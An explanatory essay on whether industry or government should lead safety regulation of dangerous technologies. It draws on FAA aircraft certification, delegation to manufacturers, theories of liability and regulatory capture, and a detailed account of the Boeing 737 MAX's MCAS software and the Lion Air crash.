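# Industry or Government as Primary Regulator of High-Stakes Technology: The Boeing 737 MAX and Other Aviation Evidence

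## Who can regulate a dangerous technology, and how aircraft are approved

Companies and governments share the work of keeping dangerous products safe, and the split varies widely by industry. They disagree, as do outside observers, about who should be the primary regulator, meaning the party with the main say in setting safety standards, checking compliance and stopping a product. Some people would leave that role to the firms that build the technology, because they know it best, while others would give it to the state, because it has no sales to protect. This is an old argument in aviation, and it now extends to artificial intelligence. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in November 2026 against trusting big technology firms to regulate themselves. Wheeler had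 made a similar case that September in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

Much of the evidence comes from one aircraft model, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of them crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that approves and oversees aircraft, had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed both the company and the agency.

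Hardly anyone in this dispute wants either industry or government to do all the regulating, so the disagreement is over which should be primary. Because both have a role, people can describe the same system in opposite terms. The FAA maintains that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained of an earlier version of the same arrangement that "the regulated are regulating themselves", a remark that appears in the FAA's own chronology of the programme. Each description is fair for part of the system, and dividing regulation into separate tasks helps show which part.

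### Four jobs

Regulating a dangerous technology involves four tasks. The first is setting the standard, which means deciding what counts as safe enough. The second is testing the product to produce the evidence. The third is approval, the decision that the evidence meets the standard and the product may go into use. The fourth is enforcement, which means carrying out inspections, imposing penalties, and withdrawing products that turn out to be unsafe.

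Industry or government can do any of these jobs without doing the others. For example, engineers' associations write many of the technical standards that later become law. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a California rule that requires car air-conditioning repairers to own equipment meeting a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. Governments can also set only the result they want and let the firm choose the method, or they can require the firm to write its own plan for managing risk and then hold it to that plan, in which case the firm drafts part of its own standard.

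Governments leave testing to firms more readily than any other regulatory job. Drug makers test new medicines, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data. Governments delegate approval less often, but MPR News' *Not just airplanes* describes American railways certifying their own engineers and conductors, and owners of offshore oil rigs carrying out their own annual certifications. Private companies can even enforce rules. Large retailers write workplace-safety rules into their supply contracts, send inspectors to the factories, and drop suppliers that fail.

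Under self-regulation, firms set and check their own safety rules, either alone or through an industry body. Clark and Hadfield object that this leaves no one politically accountable, although they grant that firms often adopt such rules to avoid government regulation. Under delegation, a government agency lets a firm's employees make official safety findings on the agency's behalf and keeps the right to withdraw that power.

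A third-party assessor is separate from both the developer and the government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, for example, the Obama administration required well operators to hire independent outsiders for safety checks. A supervised self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body whose binding rules a government agency approves and can override. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Licensing means that a product may not be released without government approval.

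| Form | Sets the standard | Tests | Approves | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Firms or their industry body | Firms | Firms | Firms or their industry body |
| Delegation | Government | Mostly the firm | The firm's employees for delegated findings, government for the rest | Government |
| Third-party assessment | Government, a standards body or the assessor | The assessor | The assessor, or government on the assessor's evidence | Whoever demands the certificate: a government, an insurer, a customer |
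| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, with a government agency's consent | The industry body | The industry body | The industry body first, the agency behind it |
| Licensing | Government | Usually the applicant | Government | Government, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |

A country can combine these arrangements. Licensing determines who gives the final permission, but not who does the checking beforehand. American aircraft certification is a licensing system that delegates much of the checking to industry, so someone who wants "licensing, as in aviation" and someone who wants "industry expertise, as in aviation" may have the same institution in mind.

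### How an airliner gets approved

A US airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers, and it remains subject to FAA orders afterwards. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process before mass production into seven phases and lists separate duties for the manufacturer and the agency in each.

The first approval is the type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies, and the FAA assigns a project manager and makes an initial assessment of the risks. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. When existing rules do not fit a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, grant an exemption, or accept an alternative that the manufacturer shows is equally safe. The government therefore sets the standard, but partly in response to the company's proposals.

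Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will demonstrate compliance with each regulation. The FAA evaluates the plans and decides whether the methods are technically sound. During the long stage that follows, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments, and runs ground and flight tests. The FAA inspects the prototypes to see that they match the design, authorises the official flight tests, and checks compliance first in detail and then for the aeroplane as a whole.

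In aircraft certification, the company *shows* that a part of the design meets a rule, and the FAA *finds* that it does. A finding is the official judgement. Manufacturers have always done the showing in every country that certifies aircraft, and this is uncontroversial. Delegation matters because it also lets the company make some of the findings.

At the end of the process, the manufacturer certifies that the design meets the agreed certification basis, and the FAA verifies that every requirement has been met and issues the certificate. A new version of an older aircraft can instead receive an amended type certificate, which builds on its predecessor's approval. According to the FAA, an amended certificate typically takes three to five years, and a certificate for a new type takes five to nine. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the MAX in January 2012 and received it in March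 2017.

The second approval concerns the factory. The FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, including its control of suppliers and materials, and issues a production certificate that allows the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design. The third is the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an aircraft as built conforms to the approved design and is safe to fly. Each aircraft needs its own. According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder of a production certificate may obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". Authorised company employees may also issue this final approval themselves, after inspecting the aircraft and reviewing its records, and send the paperwork to the FAA afterwards.

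The FAA continues to oversee aircraft after they are approved. Under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the current federal rules on companies with delegated authority, a firm must monitor reported problems with anything it has approved, tell the FAA about any condition that could be unsafe, investigate when the agency requires it, and provide the information needed for a fix. The FAA can then ground a fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify every affected aircraft. The government has kept these enforcement powers throughout, but it relies on the manufacturer for much of the information that would prompt it to use them.

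### From insurers to delegated companies

The first organisation to certify American aircraft was Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body independent of the manufacturers. In the early 1920s insurers were paying for crashes they could not prevent, so their association asked the laboratory to register pilots, write manufacturing standards, and inspect and certify finished aeroplanes. The laboratory employed 33 inspectors on this work between 1921 and 1925, according to *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA From the Time When UL* (Negroni, 2019). It thus held three of the four jobs, but it had no power over a pilot or builder who could do without insurance.

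The arrangement ended as people began to see how large flying would become, and that it would cross borders and need public infrastructure. Much of the push for federal rules came from the industry. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, an agency history of the first federal aviation regulator, those with commercial interests in air transport pressed the government to establish safety standards. Many aviation leaders thought the public would not trust flying without them. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists their opponents as people who distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. By that December, a federal inspector had examined his first aircraft and the first regulations were out. The episode shows that industries do not always resist regulation, though these firms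 wanted it because a government certificate was a way to get customers.

The government began delegating almost at once, appointing fifty private doctors in 1927 to examine pilots. By 1940 it was also appointing private engineers and manufacturing inspectors to act for it, many of them employees of the firms whose work they examined. In the 1950s it started delegating to whole companies, beginning with makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the practice its lasting legal basis. Later schemes covered firms that modify aircraft and firms that repair them. According to the FAA's chronology, the justification for every expansion was that private designees would serve the public faster and at lower cost to the government.

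At the 1973 hearing where Brooks made his complaint, the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, was less critical. He testified that the problems the board had seen were isolated and generally concerned how the FAA ran the programme, not the idea of delegating. People still disagree about whether the problem is delegation itself or how it is managed.

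In *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the FAA merged its company schemes into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It also widened the range of tasks it could delegate and opened the programme to firms that held no FAA certificate. Its main reason was that its staff had not kept up with certification work, which had grown fivefold in fifty years, by a 1993 government estimate. The FAA added that, in its experience of managing delegated organisations, their approvals had proved equal in quality to its own. It denied that the programme introduced "self-certification".

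Of 36 commenters on the proposal, 11 supported it in general and 14 opposed it. The supporters included the main manufacturers' associations. The opponents included United Airlines and two unions representing FAA staff, and more than one commenter said the agency should spend its money on hiring inspectors. The manufacturers stood to save time and the unions stood to lose work, so both had an interest in the outcome, but United's objection is harder to attribute to self-interest.

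Congress then went further in the same direction with the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which became law a month after Boeing applied to certify the MAX and directed the agency to work with industry on streamlining certification. By the following year, people outside the FAA were performing more than 90 percent of certification tasks, according to a government report cited in Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*. That figure doesn't measure the importance of the tasks. An agency could still be the primary regulator if it knew which tasks were critical and kept those for itself.

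The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 widened delegation again, but accounts differ on how. Brookings describes the law as expanding the FAA's authority to delegate. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019), a trade-press commentary on New York Times reporting, describes it as removing the agency's freedom to decide whether to delegate at all. A regulator stays in charge if it can choose whether to delegate, but loses some control to the companies if it must. The Act also required the FAA to set up an office to oversee its delegated companies more consistently. The law cannot explain the approval of the MAX, which the FAA had completed a year and a half earlier.

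### Inside an ODA unit

An ODA has two parts, the holder and the unit. The holder is the company, such as Boeing. The unit is a group of two or more people within the company who perform the delegated work. A group of FAA staff called the organization management team supervises the company.

A unit's powers depend on its authorisation. Under the FAA's *Order 8100.15B with Chg 3*, a firm with an ODA for type certification can manage a certification programme, make findings and issue airworthiness certificates, but only the FAA can issue the original or amended type certificate. Some other ODA holders, typically repair stations and operators, can issue the design approvals for modifications. The FAA can also reserve particular findings for itself, and unit members may not issue a certificate until the FAA has made those findings.

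Legally, a unit member at work is a representative of the FAA's Administrator, separate from the company and independent of it. The company must give members enough authority and time, and must keep them free of conflicting duties and of pressure from the rest of the firm. In every practical respect, though, they are the company's people. Part of a unit may consist of outside or part-time staff, but its lead administrator has to be a full-time employee of the firm. Manufacturers pay their designees. The company selects the members, appoints them and removes them, following procedures in a manual that the FAA has approved, as FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026) sets out. This is the largest change from the older system of individual designees, in which the government itself chose the engineer. Under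 an ODA it chooses the company, and the company chooses the engineer. (Since January 2022 new unit members at aircraft design firms have needed FAA approval too.)

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) saw "inherent conflicts of interest" in this position. An engineer who refuses to make a finding may be holding up the product of the employer who decides on her pay and her next job. The FAA's rules forbid the employer to use that power against her, but the employer still has it. After the MAX crashes, Sandy Murdock, a former deputy administrator of the FAA, suggested that independent laboratories do the technical work and Boeing pay for it. This would solve only part of the problem, because the engineer's career would no longer depend on Boeing but the money would still come from the company.

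The FAA's powers apply mainly to the company. When FAA supervisors find that a unit member is performing badly, they record the problem and require the company to correct it. The agency may also suspend or terminate an entire ODA at any time and for any reason, and the company cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. But someone else would then have to do the delegated work. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require another $1.8 billion and about 10,000 more staff. Elwell was defending the system at the time, and his estimate is best treated as rough. As of 2025, the FAA's whole Aircraft Certification Service had a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists.

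## The theoretical arguments for industry and for government

One argument for leaving safety mainly to industry is that companies know more about their technology than regulators do. The designers of a flight-control system know how it behaved in tests, which alternatives they dropped and which parts still worry them. A government engineer learns most of this from documents the company wrote. Boeing and similar firms also pay better than the government, so the FAA struggles to attract and keep engineers, as Brookings points out. And a company can assign a specialist to a question the day it comes up, while an agency must also handle other applicants.

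On 27 March 2019, seventeen days after the second MAX crash, Elwell told Congress that ending delegation would require the FAA to hire 10,000 employees at a cost of $1.8 billion. *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, shows that he was answering Senator Jerry Moran, who had asked whether the FAA could certify aircraft without delegated companies. The estimate comes to $180,000 per employee, which looks like a year's pay and overheads, so the cost would probably recur annually, though Elwell did not specify. Airlines serving the United States carry roughly a billion passengers a year, and a charge of under $2 on each would cover it. Finding the people would be harder, since the FAA would need to hire more than seven times as many as its certification service now employs. Taking back only the most dangerous decisions would require far fewer people,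 but Elwell's estimate does not cover that option.

Elwell also told Moran that delegation was not a way to stretch the agency's resources, which seems inconsistent with an estimate of how far it stretches them. His claim that European regulators delegate more than the FAA does is a better defence, because it suggests that heavy delegation can coexist with a good safety record. Senator Richard Blumenthal accused the agency of doing "safety on the cheap". He argued that if the manufacturer holds the facts and its own employees make the critical decisions, the FAA cannot know when to overrule them. Elwell and Blumenthal agree that the company knows more, but disagree about whether that is a reason to use its engineers or to worry about them.

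### Reputation, liability and the market for safety

A firm's superior knowledge protects the public only if the firm has a reason to act on it. Customers may desert a company whose products kill people, and courts may make it pay damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the basic model of how courts affect precaution. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of precaution for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses that level. The court only has to observe the harm, and no official has to understand the product.

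Aviation seems to be a favorable case for this argument. Some analysts hold that aircraft makers are very likely to suffer for skimping on safety, because crashes tend to follow soon after the mistake and investigators establish who was responsible. Brookings reports this argument but considers the MAX evidence against it. One case is weak evidence about incentives in general, since a firm can misjudge a risk it has strong reason to avoid. The argument depends more on the size of the penalties, which economists can measure from share prices and lost orders.

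In *Does self-regulation sufficiently protect consumers?*, Van Doren (2019), a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, responds to the MAX with a more radical position. People differ in how much risk they will accept, and Van Doren argues that a free market can serve all of them because some firms will pay for evidence that their products are safe and others will sell more cheaply without it. Underwriters Laboratories and kosher certification both provide such evidence privately. In this view, government approval weakens the incentive to be safer, because a company gains little from it if customers think that everything on sale is already safe. When lead paint was found on toys imported from China, for example, the suppliers asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission for more regulation instead of switching to safer American toys at higher prices.

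Van Doren adds that second-guessing every design decision would be prohibitively expensive for the government. An agency that attracts scrutiny only after disasters would also demand more safety than the public would pay for. Delegation cuts the expense, but he thinks it leaves a system "closer to laissez faire than the public realizes". In his view, firms therefore avoid the scrutiny they would face if people knew nobody else was checking.

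This argument does not defend the FAA's system, and someone who favours government regulation could accept most of it and conclude that the government should do the checking properly. Van Doren's remedy also suits groceries better than airliners. A shopper can look for a kosher label on each item, but passengers generally choose a flight by price and time, and few could evaluate evidence about the aircraft's control software. Regulators also do not always favour caution. In March 2019 the FAA waited for more data while other countries grounded the MAX.

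### Captured regulators

A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists and economists call regulatory capture. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

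Only the state can lawfully compel people, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might profit from that power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. The public puts up with this because the cost to each voter is small and finding out about it takes effort. Stigler thought that informed voters would have rejected the oil import quotas, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year, had they been asked.

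Some of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. He found all three patterns, and together they accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

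These examples mostly concern competition, and safety approval is a different sort of favour. A manufacturer wants its own approvals quickly but may not mind if its rivals wait. The economist Sam Peltzman has proposed a less absolute version of the theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a safety rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For instance, an established drug company can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires more easily than a small one can. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

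Regulatory capture can also happen when officials move between industry and the agency that regulates it. Brookings cites Ali Bahrami, who left the FAA for a trade group that advocated for Boeing and then returned as the agency's head of aviation safety. Elwell had spent five years at the Aerospace Industries Association and two at the airlines' trade association before he became the FAA's deputy head. Careers like these might make officials sympathetic to manufacturers. But they would also be common if most people who understand aircraft have worked for the companies that make or fly them.

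Regulatory capture is a strong objection to trusting the government blindly, but a weaker argument for making industry the primary regulator. If a company already has too much influence over the people who check it, employing them gives it more. The argument supports industry regulation only if, as Van Doren also claims, a captured agency does harm of its own by reassuring the public or keeping out safer competitors.

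### The case for government

Profit and safety often coincide, and the case for government rests on the cases where they conflict. Joel Bakan, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues in Salon's *Boeing 737 Max crashes were not isolated events* (2020) that companies must put profit first, so self-regulation will always put the public last. That goes too far, because even a firm that cares only about profit will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it expects to avoid. The problem is that some losses fall on other people, so the firm may skip precautions that would prevent them.

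Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. People under a flight path bought nothing from the manufacturer and cannot bargain with it. Passengers are customers of the airline, but they may be unable to judge what they are buying. Shavell shows that if customers knew exactly how dangerous each product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and firms would have the right incentives even without lawsuits. Without that knowledge, a dangerous firm faces no market penalty until something goes wrong.

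The courts might then fill the gap. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations that should determine when they can do so without help from a regulator.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. If private firms know more than the authorities, liability works better than regulation because it leaves the decision to the firms. For aircraft, this mostly favours leaving decisions to the manufacturer, although an agency that receives incident reports from many airlines and manufacturers may notice problems that a single company would miss.

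Another consideration is whether the firm could pay for the harm. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) object in *Litigation and Regulation* that this applies mainly to small firms, whereas governments often regulate large and well-insured ones. The objection has some force for airliners, whose makers are very large.

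The third consideration is whether the firm might escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the pollution that made people ill. Courts can compensate by raising damages. If only half of offenders get caught, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care, as long as offenders can pay. Aircraft makers are less likely to escape, since investigators look into every major crash.

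The last factor is administrative cost. A liability system incurs costs only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a National Academies chapter from 1994, suggests that lawsuits may therefore be the cheaper way to control very improbable events. Lawsuits are still expensive when they happen, and Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

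By these tests, the case for regulating airliners is less one-sided than the case for regulating a slow-acting poison whose maker may be gone before anyone falls ill. But Shavell was comparing regulation with liability, which also depends on government because the courts are part of the state. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither method is necessarily better and that combining them is usually better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and firms may escape paying for the harm they cause.

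Regulation can even help regulated firms. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, so companies cannot predict what they will have to pay, and some useful products never reach the market. With a safety standard set in advance, a company knows how much precaution is enough. Early airlines may have wanted federal rules in the 1920s partly for this reason.

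### A worked example

Suppose a new airliner has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster during its service life. A redesign would cost $400 million and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The disaster would do $30 billion of harm, counting the deaths, the grounded fleet and the disruption to travel. (These numbers are invented.) The redesign lowers the probability by 1.8 percentage points, so on average it saves society

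0.018 × $30 billion = $540 million,

and it is worth doing.

The manufacturer does a different sum. Suppose it can lose at most $20 billion, because beyond that point it is bankrupt and has nothing left to pay with. Its expected saving is

0.018 × $20 billion = $360 million,

which is less than the redesign costs, so it declines. Nobody at the company has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. The redesign would pay only if the company had more than about $22.2 billion to lose.

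If the redesign takes six months and the company loses $200 million of profit to a competitor in that time, the total cost rises to $600 million. The company would then decline even if it could pay for the whole $30 billion of harm, because the redesign would be worth only $540 million to it. Yet most of the $200 million is not a loss to society, because the competitor earns it. Competition can therefore keep liability from prompting a redesign that would benefit society, even when the company can pay for all the harm.

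If we leave the rival aside for now, the government could reverse the company's decision by making it insure the $10 billion that it could not pay. An insurer that understood the aircraft would charge about $200 million to cover the original design and $20 million for the safer one. The $180 million difference would bring the company's total saving to $540 million, more than the redesign would cost. An insurer that could not tell the designs apart would charge the same for both, and the company would still decline the redesign. Shavell notes that insurers can easily check whether a safety device is present, but may find it hard to tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff.

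The government could instead require airliner manufacturers to hold at least $23 billion in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude some firms that should be in business. An established manufacturer might welcome the exclusion of those firms, for the reasons Stigler gives.

The sums above assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a redesign would free it from damages. If the whole $20 billion consists of damages, the saving from a redesign rises from $360 million to $400 million, or 2 percent of the total, which equals the cost of the redesign. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, but they require a court that can tell whether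 the redesign was necessary.

Unlike these remedies, a safety rule that binds both manufacturers can reduce the pressure from a rival, at least if both have similar work to do, because neither then gains by skipping it. Licensing goes further because the company could lose the whole product. Suppose the aircraft would earn $5 billion and the regulator will reject it if it notices the flaw. Even with the $200 million cost of delay, the company does better to redesign once the regulator has a little over a 5 percent chance of noticing. An agency would be more likely to order a repair than to ban the aircraft, so the chance of noticing would have to be higher in practice. But a regulator can know much less than the manufacturer and still change what the manufacturer does.

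Regulators can also misjudge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. An official who takes the blame for crashes but not for delays might order the redesign even if it cost $2 billion and brought the same $540 million in benefits.

The example also assumes that the company knows the risk. If its engineers mistakenly believed that the original chance of disaster was 0.4 percent, they would expect the redesign to remove only 0.2 percentage points of risk. The company would then need $200 billion at stake before a $400 million redesign looked worthwhile. A second opinion would correct an honest mistake like this better than larger penalties would.

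### Rules written by the firm, and trust in its people

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes "enforced self-regulation" as a way to use a company's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. The government would require each company to write safety rules that fit its own operations. An agency would approve the rules or send them back for improvement. A compliance group inside the company would check that people follow them, and would have to tell the agency if management overruled it. The agency would audit the group, and violating the approved rules would be illegal.

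Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged several weaknesses. An agency would have to read separate rules for every company, companies might write rules that were easy to evade, and nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a compliance group paid by the company. They also thought a regulator should begin with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to revoking the company's licence. The milder measures work because the company knows the regulator can use the harsher ones.

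The FAA's arrangement with Boeing resembles this in some ways, since a company unit follows a manual that the agency has approved. But the FAA's most severe penalty, ending Boeing's delegated authority, is hard to use while the agency lacks the staff to take over the work. A company that understands this has less reason to respond to milder penalties. Clark and Hadfield propose a related compromise, regulatory markets, in which the government would license private regulators and oversee their results.

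John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubts that the government could do the checking itself even with enough money. His article *Trust and Technology* (2010) examines how the FAA certifies aircraft. The rules for airliners require catastrophic system failures to be extremely improbable, which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. No test can demonstrate this directly, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than a thousand years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers therefore have to judge which failures to consider and whether a test resembles real flight.

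According to Downer, that judgement depends on experience that people gain by working closely on the system, and much of it is never written down. A regulator at a distance lacks this experience, so it delegates the technical questions and assesses whether the people who will answer them are competent and trustworthy. Delegation that looks like regulatory capture may therefore be an unavoidable response to the regulator's lack of knowledge.

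If Downer is right, hiring more inspectors will help less than reformers hope. But an outsider who could not have designed a flight-control system can still ask what happens when one sensor fails, and insist on an answer. Trust in people is also a fragile basis for safety if their employer is in a hurry and can pressure them.

### What evidence could test

Each of these theories implies something about the world that could turn out to be false.

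| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms know best | Company engineers find more dangerous faults than outside reviewers of the same product | Outsiders regularly find serious faults that the company missed |
| Reputation and liability are enough | Accidents cost the maker about as much as the harm they do, and firms become safer in response | Penalties are small beside the harm, or a firm repeats its mistakes after paying |
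| Regulators are over-cautious | Agencies delay safe products more often than they approve unsafe ones | Agencies act late when they have signs of danger |
| Regulators are captured | Officials are more lenient towards powerful firms and overrule their own technical staff | Officials treat powerful and weak firms alike |
| Firms have too little to lose | Firms with few assets or little insurance take greater risks | Wealthy and well-insured firms are no safer |
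| Competition rewards haste | Firms cut corners more when they are behind a rival | Shortcuts are as common without a rival |
| Enforced self-regulation works | Company checkers do better when they can report to an agency that uses its penalties | Such powers make no difference to what the checkers report |
| Regulators can only judge people (Downer) | Extra inspectors find few additional faults, especially in novel systems | Well-informed outsiders can judge novel systems reliably |

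Some observations fit several theories. If the FAA approves a dangerous new system after a brief look, its managers may favour the manufacturer, it may have too few engineers, the company may have withheld something, or no outsider could have understood the system. To tell these explanations apart, investigators have to find out what the agency's engineers were told and whether a competent outsider with full information would have recognised the danger. If an outsider would have recognised it, better disclosure, more staff or firmer managers could have prevented the mistake. Otherwise the last of these explanations, which is Downer's, becomes more likely, and the remedy has to lie mostly inside the company.

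## What investigators found about the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a short-haul airliner with more efficient engines that its European rival Airbus announced in December 2010. Airlines ordered the A320neo in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken longer, but in August 2011 it chose instead to put new engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. That November the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 MAXs as part of a $22 billion deal, the largest single order in Boeing's history according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to *Delegated to Boeing*, a press report reposted on a pilots' forum, the MAX still ran about nine months behind the A320neo.

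An airline that already flies 737s saves money if its pilots can move to a new version without simulator training. Southwest Airlines, one of the first customers, insisted on this, and Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator time. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to keep the differences from the older 737 small and to describe them as small.

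### Why Boeing added MCAS

The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, and the control column became easier to pull at a point where the rules require it to become harder. A nose that rises too far can lead to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The software reads the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle is too large, it tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

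The original MCAS acted only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle of attack and a strong g-force. During flight testing Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in 2016 it extended MCAS to cover that case. Because a stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall without turning hard. After that, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor was enough to set off MCAS in ordinary flight.

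The MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. Certification rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, but they require less protection against less serious failures. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) explains that Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to use one sensor because the company's safety analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic. That rating depended on an assumption about how fast a pilot would react.

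The fullest technical account of that assumption is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing expected a pilot to take one second to notice a false activation and three more to respond, by which time the stabiliser would have moved

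0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

and the pilot could easily correct that. A full 2.5-degree movement takes a little over nine seconds. After Boeing enlarged MCAS, its own revised assessment concluded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds might be unable to recover, which would make the failure catastrophic. So the rating depended on a difference of six seconds in a pilot's response. One of Boeing's test pilots had already taken longer than ten seconds in a simulator session in 2012.

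Boeing's four-second figure came from FAA guidance written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second part to 1968 guidance on autopilots and found no studies that supported it. FAA research on private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots had also found much longer reaction times, even for failures the pilots expected.

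A second assumption concerned probability. A failure that the rules class as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, should happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. To reach that target, Boeing multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range at the time. With that allowance,

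10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷,

and the equipment itself could fail once in 10,000 hours. The team objected that this was not standard practice, because the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests. Both crashes began in an ordinary climb after take-off.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a nearly new MAX. Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The mechanic should have tested the sensor after installing it. He supplied photographs of a test, but investigators determined that they showed a different aircraft.

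On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain reported the warning messages he had seen but did not mention using the switches, and the crew who took the aircraft the next morning did not know they might need them. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

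When a pilot used the electric switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it started again if the sensor reading was still too high. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) lists these repeated commands as a separate safety issue from MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

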